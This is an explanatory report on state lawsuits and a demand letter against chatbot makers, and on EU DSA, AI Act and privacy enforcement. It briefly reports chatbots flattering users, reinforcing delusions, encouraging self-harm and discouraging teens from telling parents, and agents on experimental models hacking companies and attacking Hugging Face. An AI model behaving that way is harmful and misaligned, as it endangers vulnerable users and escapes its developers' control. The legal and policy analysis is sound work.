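The definition of a delusional output is much broader. It covers anything false or likely to mislead the user, including replies in which the chatbot presents itself as a living being. The attorneys general had in mind replies such as "you're not hallucinating this", which one chatbot gave a user, but a wrong date for a battle would also meet the definition. No company could promise to prevent every such output. Several of the demands apply only to "potentially harmful" outputs, but the attorneys general did not explain how to identify them.

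The attorneys general offered uneven evidence. They relied largely on news reports to link chatbots to deaths, domestic violence, poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. For eight of their ten examples of disturbing conversations with children, they cited a single report by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group whose researchers had used test accounts to pose as children on Character.AI. Those conversations are useful evidence about Character.AI but provide almost none about Apple or Microsoft, which received the same letter.

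The attorneys general said the companies might be breaching four legal duties: to warn users of risks, to avoid marketing defective products, to avoid unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and to protect children's privacy online. They also called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine people's ability to choose freely. Under that theory, a state could challenge how a chatbot keeps people talking even if no single reply is false or dangerous. The law firm Fox Rothschild warned that a business offering consumers a chatbot it did not develop might also be liable.

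Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, reported that the attorneys general were also threatening criminal prosecution. The attorneys general did point out that encouraging a crime, coercing someone into suicide and giving mental health advice without a license can all be illegal. Prosecutors would probably struggle with the first two, because they would usually have to prove intent or knowledge, and a company rarely knows what its chatbot is about to tell a particular user.

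### What the attorneys general asked for

The attorneys general asked the companies to run "reasonable and appropriate" tests for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs, and to publish the results, before releasing a model. They did not specify a test or a passing score, so a company could comply by designing an easy test. Outside researchers could see how easy it was if the company published enough detail.

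A company that could not stop dangerous outputs was to recall the product. Recalling most chatbots is simpler than recalling cars, because the developer can replace a model on its own servers for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Recalling a model that people have downloaded is nearly impossible, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

Notifying users who had received harmful outputs would be harder. A company would first have to scan private chats and judge which replies were harmful. Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, so some scanning is feasible. Replies that agree too readily with a false belief may be much harder for software to detect, because the same reply can be harmless to one user and dangerous to another.

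The attorneys general also wanted each company to tie performance reviews to safety as well as growth, and to name executives responsible for these outputs. If a state later sued, its lawyers would know which executives to question under oath.

The independent audits that the attorneys general demand would do more to improve the evidence, because regulators would no longer have to depend entirely on a company's account of its own tests. State and federal regulators could review the audits, and academics and civil society groups could test systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

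Other demands covered what happens after something goes wrong. Companies were to keep a public log of incidents and a timeline for responding, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. They were also to publish rules for when they would report conversations about violence, self-harm or illegal drugs to parents, police or mental health professionals. British Columbia later sued OpenAI over this issue, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

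### The January 16 deadline

The deadline had no legal force. The attorneys general wrote "please confirm" and cited no statute requiring an answer. They asked companies to email their replies to four officials, along with dates for a meeting. They did not ask for public replies, so users might not learn which of the sixteen changes a company had accepted, if any.

Even a cooperative company had reason to keep its commitments vague. If it publicly promised to test every model for sycophancy and then skipped a test, a state could sue it for deceptive practices. The request for firm commitments may therefore have led companies to word their promises carefully more than it led them to run new tests.

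Ignoring the letter carried a different risk, because a state can later use it as evidence that a company knew about the dangers. In Arizona, the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the state's consumer fraud law, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was the kind the law prohibits. Arizona did not sign the letter, but its lawyers can still cite it.

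Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia had signed the letter, while Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had not. Texas, which was not one of the eight, had not signed it either. The letter went to thirteen companies, but the October suits concern only OpenAI.

### The eight suits of October 14

Each of the eight states sued in its own courts. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said this let each state use its own consumer law, and Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraska parents on the jury, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026). Separate suits are also harder for OpenAI to combine, because a federal court generally cannot take over a case that a state brings in its own courts under its own law. The company will probably have to defend itself before eight judges who may disagree.

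The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer. They say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

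Most of the claims rest on general consumer law that doesn't mention AI. Iowa sued under its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas under its Consumer Protection Act, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). Nebraska sued under two such laws and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which specifically covers children's use of online services.

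Iowa's lawyers cite lawsuits by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and by others who say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe. This adds no independent evidence, because Iowa is repeating allegations that no court has tested. To prove the allegations, its lawyers will need the chat logs and someone to explain them. The attorneys general also pointed to research on critical thinking and to OpenAI's admissions that its agents had hacked into companies. Those admissions are stronger evidence because the company made them against its interest, but they concern security and have little to do with how ChatGPT responds to teenagers.

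The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would be unusual in a consumer protection case, because a judge would have to connect a past deception of consumers to a model they may never use.

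OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", though no system can be perfect. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a company statement that lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and calls for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". Two months before the suits, the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards. It requires users to be at least 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18.

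OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, Levy reported. Both figures may be correct without answering the allegations, because the states are mainly concerned with the few teenagers who use ChatGPT heavily. If 95 of 100 teenagers spent 5 minutes a day on it and the other 5 spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

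### The Texas suit

On October 23, Paxton sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Collin County district court on two counts. The first, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers and promoted a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). The second, under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it, and that parents don't get the controls the law requires.

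Texas may find the deception count easier to win. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the state reads the deception law as covering any deceptive practice by a business, even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm.

The SCOPE Act covers digital services that let users interact socially with one another, so OpenAI can argue that a chatbot falls outside it. Texas might point to features such as group chats. OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their account activity in January 2026, and the parties may also disagree about whether such an estimate, which falls short of verification, counts as an age check.

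Like Iowa, Texas borrows much of its evidence. It cites the death of a teenager, Sam Nelson, after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine kratom, a plant-based drug, with Xanax. It also cites a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and says both attackers used ChatGPT beforehand. Their use of ChatGPT does not show that it changed what they did, so the content of their conversations matters much more than whether they had them.

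Texas wants the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. It also wants to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the model's safeguards and cleared its release. That order would put OpenAI in roughly the position of a drug manufacturer, which needs approval before it can sell a new drug. The court would first have to decide which harms the evaluator should test for and how rare they must be for a model to pass. OpenAI might also find it impractical to keep one state on an older model, so a judge in Collin County could delay releases for the whole country.

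Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit. She noted that Paxton was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. These facts are a fair reason to question why Texas sued OpenAI first, but they don't affect whether the allegations are true.

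In early December 2026, the eight suits and the Texas case were less than two months old, and their claims were still allegations. A defendant in OpenAI's position usually asks the judge to dismiss the case before it has to turn over many documents, and a trial is often more than a year away.

### Other state suits against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, also names Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. In November, Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

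California sued OpenAI in the same month over a different kind of harm. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

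| State | Date in 2026 | Main allegation | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing serious risks | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrender of profits and an injunction |
| Eight states | October 14 | ChatGPT harms children, and OpenAI misleads consumers about its safety | Changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages |
| Texas | October 23 | OpenAI misrepresents ChatGPT's safety and lacks required protections for children | A ban for minors, outside approval of new models and up to $10,000 per violation |
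| California | Mid-November | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | Abatement of a public nuisance, an injunction and civil penalties |
| Oregon | November 17 | OpenAI endangers children and lies to parents | $2.035 billion |

The size of a penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If the maximum is $10,000 per violation, a court could impose up to $1 billion by counting each of 100,000 teenage users, but only up to $100,000 by counting ten misleading statements. The amount a state demands is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can prove.

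### Cases against Character.AI and Meta

Character Technologies stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. Families had sued the company by then, but no state had. Informal pressure from states may have contributed, along with the families' lawsuits, to a larger change than many settlements achieve. Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

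Meta has faced the largest penalties and settlement so far, mostly over its social networks. New Mexico's investigators set up test accounts on Facebook and Instagram, posed as children, and recorded what happened to them. In March 2026 a jury imposed $375 million in penalties. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so there were at least 75,000 violations. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that in August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Also in August, Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every state for $18 billion, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Levy reported that Meta also agreed to stronger safety measures for children and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

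### What lawsuits bring to light

In January 2026, court filings in New Mexico's case also made public some internal Meta emails about its AI companion chatbots. Citing the emails, the state alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to the chatbots even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversation. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. A company would be unlikely to volunteer such emails in reply to a demand letter.

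The state obtained them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents, sworn written answers and testimony from the other. A company answering a letter chooses what to discuss, but in a deposition a lawyer can show an email to the person who wrote it and question them under oath about what happened next. A civil investigative demand can produce much of the same material, but in a lawsuit the company can also question the state's witnesses and present its own experts, which tests the evidence more thoroughly.

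In the OpenAI cases, the most useful thing to find out may be when the company learned that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Florida's announcement of its suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Emails and test reports could show whether employees gave such warnings, who read them and whether ChatGPT's launch dates changed. They could also clear the company by showing that managers investigated and acted on each warning.

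Discovery has the same gaps as an FTC order, such as privileged advice and tests that nobody ran. Judges often issue protective orders that let companies mark documents as confidential. The public then sees only what the lawyers file openly or use at trial, which is how the Meta emails came out.

An early settlement can keep evidence from the public. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, including the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury will hear the evidence in those cases. State settlements are usually public, so people can see what the company agreed to pay and change, but often not the documents that led it to settle.

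States can also negotiate for those documents. Opsahl reported that Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach compared the October suits to the states' cases over tobacco and opioids. Under their 1998 settlements with the states, tobacco companies had to publish millions of pages of internal records, which researchers still use to study what the companies knew about smoking. A similar archive from OpenAI would have to leave out users' private conversations, but it could include test results, internal warnings and the reasons for releasing each model.

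## European Union duties to assess, audit and disclose risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires the largest online services to write an assessment of their own risks every year, pay an outside auditor to check their compliance, and publish the results. American regulators usually have to ask for a company's safety records, often after someone has been hurt. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, extended the DSA duties to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to face them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). A second law, the AI Act, requires developers to assess the models behind such products.

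### The yearly cycle

The Commission starts the cycle by designating a service as a "very large" platform or search engine. The final text of the DSA, published by the Council of the EU, sets the following steps. The dates for ChatGPT are approximate.

| Step | DSA article | Time limit | For ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | 33 | Extra duties begin four months after notification | Duties begin around January 1, 2027 |
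| Risk assessment | 34 | By the day the duties begin, then at least yearly | First one due around January 1, 2027 |
| Mitigation | 35 | No separate deadline | From the same date |
| Content moderation report | 42 | Within two months, then every six months | Around March 1, 2027 |
| Independent audit | 37 | At least once a year | First report due around the end of 2027 |
| Reply to the auditor's recommendations | 37 | One month | By early 2028 |
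| Publication of the assessment and audit | 42 | Within three months of receiving the audit report | By about the end of March 2028 |

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI's deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December 2026. In early December, OpenAI therefore did not yet have to deliver anything under the extra duties.

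### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

A service qualifies for designation if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI publishes a figure that counts only people who use ChatGPT's search features. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* puts this figure at 11.2 million in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2025) reports that the next figure was 120.4 million and that the Commission said it was "currently assessing" the information. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, by which time OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for the six months to September 30, 2026 at 185.6 million.

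The Commission published OpenAI's count without endorsing the method behind it. An error would hardly have affected the designation, since the count was more than three times the threshold, but it would matter more to anyone trying to measure harm. To calculate what share of users become distressed or dependent, a researcher needs the number of people who talk to ChatGPT, which a count of search users does not provide.

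ChatGPT does not fit the DSA easily. The law covers intermediaries, which mostly carry or find information that other people supply, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. ChatGPT also isn't much like an online platform such as Facebook, which spreads users' posts to the public, because most ChatGPT replies go to one person.

The definition of a search engine fits ChatGPT better. Article 3(j) covers services that let people search "in principle, all websites" and that return results in any format, which can include a few paragraphs of prose. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall making this argument in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. The Commission has now called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to prompts by searching the web, according to Euronews'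 *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects other makers of AI assistants with live web search to study the decision closely. But the Commission's reasoning would not apply to a chatbot that cannot search the web, however many people confide in it.

### Search and ordinary conversation

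People who confide in ChatGPT are mostly not searching the web, so it matters whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. The Commission designated "ChatGPT" as a whole. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* says this leaves open whether the Commission will apply the DSA to the entire service or only to the features that work like a search engine. The narrower approach has a precedent. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

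The argument for wider coverage is based on Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from the design, functioning and use of its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that ChatGPT's chat function could be one of these related systems. The European Commission has also said it will be able to investigate the functions behind a designated service and, "where applicable", any related system.

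Suppose a teenager talks to ChatGPT for three hours about wanting to die. OpenAI could leave that conversation out of its risk assessment if only search is covered, unless ChatGPT looked something up. If the chat function counts as a related system, long conversations like this are among the first things OpenAI should assess. The second reading is more convincing, because users type into the same box either way and ChatGPT can move between conversation and search within one exchange. OpenAI might still dispute it in court. Amazon challenged its designation itself, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025).

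### What the risk assessment must contain

OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment by the day the extra duties begin. Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security; and
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

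For each risk, the company must consider how severe and how probable the harm is, and how its algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and handling of data affect the risk. ChatGPT began showing ads to some European users in August 2026. A company that sells ads can earn more when people spend longer with its product, so OpenAI should have to explain whether ads give it a reason to prolong conversations.

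Like the FTC's chatbot study, the DSA covers potential harm as well as proven injury. Even a rare harm could affect many people. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 185.6 million European search users became seriously dependent on it, that would be about 186,000 people.

Like the American attorneys general's December 2025 letter, the DSA does not prescribe a test or a passing score. But the Commission can demand the risk assessment's supporting documents, which the company must keep for at least three years, and can fine the company if the assessment is inadequate.

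In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risks posed by illegal products, PPC Land reports. The poor assessment was itself the violation, and a chatbot maker could commit the same violation by analysing the risk of self-harm carelessly.

A company must also assess the risks again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. For ChatGPT, that might include a new voice that sounds more like a friend, or a longer memory for personal conversations. The company is the first to judge which features qualify. If it wrongly excludes one, the Commission may find out only after millions of people have used it.

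Once OpenAI has identified a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The law's examples include changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms and adding age verification or parental controls. A company can easily show that it has added a break reminder, but to show that the reminder is effective, it needs to measure what users do afterwards.

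### What an audit can establish

The company chooses and pays the auditor, which raises a question about independence that applies to auditing in general. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for how audits are done. Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. The company must give them access to the necessary data, including personal data, and to its staff, premises, computer systems and testing environments.

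The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot is dangerous, because a company could get a negative one for a faulty advertising database while handling distressed users well. The separate conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation are more relevant to self-harm.

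When auditing a company's risk assessment, auditors must examine how the company identified and analyzed each risk, what scientific evidence it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. When auditing mitigation, they must compare how the company addressed the risk before and after it introduced a measure. Auditors who rely on samples of data choose the samples themselves and must consider groups such as minors. This improves on the FTC's chatbot study, in which the companies select the sample replies.

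Auditors must test the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for monitoring its own compliance. They have to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or decide that tests are necessary. Otherwise they can rely on analysis of the company's information. An auditor could therefore give OpenAI a positive conclusion on self-harm without posing as a suicidal teenager in a long conversation with ChatGPT. The lawsuits against OpenAI should give any auditor grounds for doubt, but the decision to test is a matter of professional judgment.

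A company that receives a less than positive audit opinion has one month to adopt a report on what it will change. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures. The auditor cannot force it to do more, so a negative audit changes the product only if the company agrees or the Commission intervenes.

### What the public can see

OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission and to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, soon after finishing it. The company does not have to publish the assessment until three months after it receives the auditor's report, and the first audit report need not be ready until a year after the duties begin, so the public may have to wait more than a year longer than the regulators. The first companies under the DSA had to complete their assessments in August 2023, and most of them became public in November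 2024.

OpenAI could therefore withhold a January 2027 assessment until the spring of 2028, and by then it will probably have replaced the model several times. It can also remove confidential material and anything that might endanger security or harm users, but it has to give the Commission the full version and explain the cuts.

Under Article 40, the Irish regulator can order OpenAI to give data to approved outside researchers, so they do not have to rely on the published reports. The researchers must be studying systemic risks or whether the company's measures against them work. They must also be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data and committed to publishing their results free of charge. A university team might ask for data showing how often teenagers have very long conversations and whether a new safeguard shortened them. OpenAI would have 15 days to object that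 it lacks access to the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

The procedure has started slowly. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for such access by the end of 2025, and that researchers had withdrawn six. Some other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can study publicly accessible data without this approval. That right is much more useful for studying Reddit, where most discussions are public, than ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

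### How the Commission investigates and fines

The Commission can send a designated company two kinds of information request under Article 67. The company can decline to answer a "simple request" but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company must reply by the deadline. The Commission can also send either kind of request to the company's auditors.

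Under Article 69, officials can inspect a company's premises, copy its records, and require explanations of its algorithms and business practices. Under Article 72, they can order access to its databases and bring in independent experts. Formal interviews under Article 68 require the person's consent, so the Commission, unlike the FTC, cannot compel an executive to sit for one. During an inspection, though, officials may question staff about the documents they find.

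The maximum fines depend on the violation:

- A company that breaches its DSA duties can owe up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.
- A company that gives misleading information, misses the deadline in a formal decision or refuses an inspection can owe up to 1%.
- A company that keeps withholding information can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, under Article 76 as it appears in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

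For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €1.4 million, compared with several hundred dollars a day for a company that ignores an FTC 6(b) order.

The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings before it can find a violation. The company may then offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of ruling against the company. These steps have no fixed deadlines. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and imposed the fine ten months later. If it moved at the same speed with ChatGPT, a fine would come in the second half of 2028.

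The Commission can sometimes act sooner against a chatbot inside a service it has already designated. In January 2026 it opened an investigation that covers Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X.

### Systemic risk under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, as well as the products built around them, such as ChatGPT. A "general-purpose" model can perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Its maker must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

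Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

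"Society as a whole" is broad enough to include the kind of damage to critical thinking that the eight American states allege. But the definition's opening words limit it to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a small, cheap model can cause the same harm, a developer can argue that the risk is not systemic.

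The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach that level, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count, but it is a weak indicator of how a chatbot will treat a lonely user.

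Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

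Companies that follow the safety chapter write a general framework for managing risk and a report on each model. They send these documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code gives public mental health as an example. Each company decides whether such a risk is serious enough to count as systemic and must justify its decision.

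Under the code, a developer also has ten days to report a death after learning that its model was involved, and fifteen days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These categories are much closer to the harms in the Raine case than the breaches, hacks and jailbreaks on the White House's list. But the duty depends on the company accepting that its model contributed to the harm, directly or indirectly, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

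### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to use four powers, mostly through the AI Office:

- Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documentation, its safety tests and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
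- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This includes developers that withhold information or refuse access to a model.

If nobody has tested a model, the FTC has no results to obtain, but the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It may do so when a developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical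 means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Such an evaluation could show that a model encourages delusions in long conversations, but not how often this happens to real users or what happens to them afterwards. The results might not apply to ChatGPT, because OpenAI adds instructions, memory and safety filters to the model.

Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models comply with the rules if those models were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. This grace period covers GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, which came out in May 2024, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025.

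EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to amend the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. They delayed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or the August 2026 date when those powers start. They also strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also develops the underlying model. That change will produce little new evidence about harm, because the AI Act does not require an ordinary chatbot to undergo a risk assessment as a product.

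As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a fine or an order to withdraw a model under these powers. It may have demanded documents, but it does not have to make such demands public.

### Emotional dependence under the two laws

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a good test of how the two laws fit together. A dependent user might withdraw from friends and feel distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Under the DSA, this harm counts as one of the "serious negative consequences" for mental well-being and, if the user is a child, also as a negative effect on minors. OpenAI would have to examine how people use the service. Useful evidence would include the hours the heaviest users spend on it, signs of attachment in their messages, and results of any A/B tests that measured distress.

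Under the AI Act, OpenAI would look mainly at what the model can do and tends to do. It might test whether the model flatters users, claims to have feelings or discourages them from seeing other people. Finding such behavior would not settle whether the risk was systemic. The code's category of harmful manipulation covers strategic attempts to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. A chatbot that is warm and always available could make people dependent without any such strategy, and a much less advanced model could have the same effect.

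The DSA is therefore the better tool for this harm, provided it covers ordinary conversation. Before the designation, Lena-Maria Boswald of Interface, a German think tank, told AFP that designation could widen OpenAI's existing risk-management duties under the AI Act, BNN Bloomberg reported. Burges Salmon warns that the duties under the two laws "do not map neatly" onto each other.

A gap could open where the AI Act and the DSA overlap. According to a recital in the AI Act, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, regulators should presume that a developer meets the Act's corresponding duties when its model is part of a service designated under the DSA, unless there is a significant systemic risk that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI might argue both that its DSA assessment already deals with mental health and that the assessment is only about search. The Commission should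 not accept both arguments, because together they would leave emotional dependence in ordinary conversation unassessed under either law.

Neither law requires the evidence that would best establish causation, such as a trial that randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot and follows their mental health for months. The Commission could criticize OpenAI for relying on weak evidence, but the company could reasonably answer that the law does not require a trial. Neither assessment would determine whether ChatGPT harmed a particular person.

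Both laws largely do not cover small companion apps. An app with two million European users is far below the DSA's threshold. If it runs on a small model, the AI Act's duties on systemic risk do not apply either. If it runs on a large model from another company, that company must assess the model, but the app's maker writes the character's personality and decides whether the character pleads with users not to leave. The AI Act does ban products of any size from using manipulative techniques, or exploiting people's vulnerabilities, in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But a regulator enforcing that ban against a small companion app would have no yearly risk assessment or audit to start from.

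## Orders to fix, restrict or suspend a product

The European Commission took 19 months to fine Temu after opening proceedings, and the shopping site stayed open throughout. Data protection authorities can act much faster. They can forbid a company to process people's data until it shows that it complies with privacy law, which stops a chatbot from operating, because it cannot answer users without processing what they type. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, and the UK Information Commissioner threatened to use it against Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. Online safety regulators usually have to start by demanding explanations, as they did over Grok's sexualized images and over four companion apps in Australia.

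| Case | Legal basis | Trigger | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | EU privacy law | A data leak, no age checks and unlawful use of data | April 30, 2023, for the main conditions | Service restored in 2023; a court annulled the later fine |
| Replika, Italy | EU privacy law | Replies unsuitable for children and no age checks | 20 days to respond | €5 million fine in 2025 |
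| My AI, UK | UK privacy law | A weak risk assessment before launch | None fixed, but a possible halt until a new assessment passed | Closed in May 2024 |
| Grok on X, UK | Online Safety Act | Sexualized images of real people, including children | Four days for a first explanation | No final decision announced |
| Grok on X, EU | Digital Services Act | The same images | None fixed | Undecided |
| Four companion apps, Australia | Online Safety Act 2021 | No suspected violation needed | Set in each notice | Answers published in March 2026 |

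### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 30, 2023, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an authority impose such a limit before it finishes investigating. The president used an emergency procedure, and the authority's full board ratified the order on April 8, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

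The order followed the March 2023 data leak that the FTC later asked about. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data or shown a legal basis for training its models on it, and that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. The service was meant for users aged 13 and over but had no age filter, which Garante Privacy (2024) said could expose children to replies unsuited to their development.

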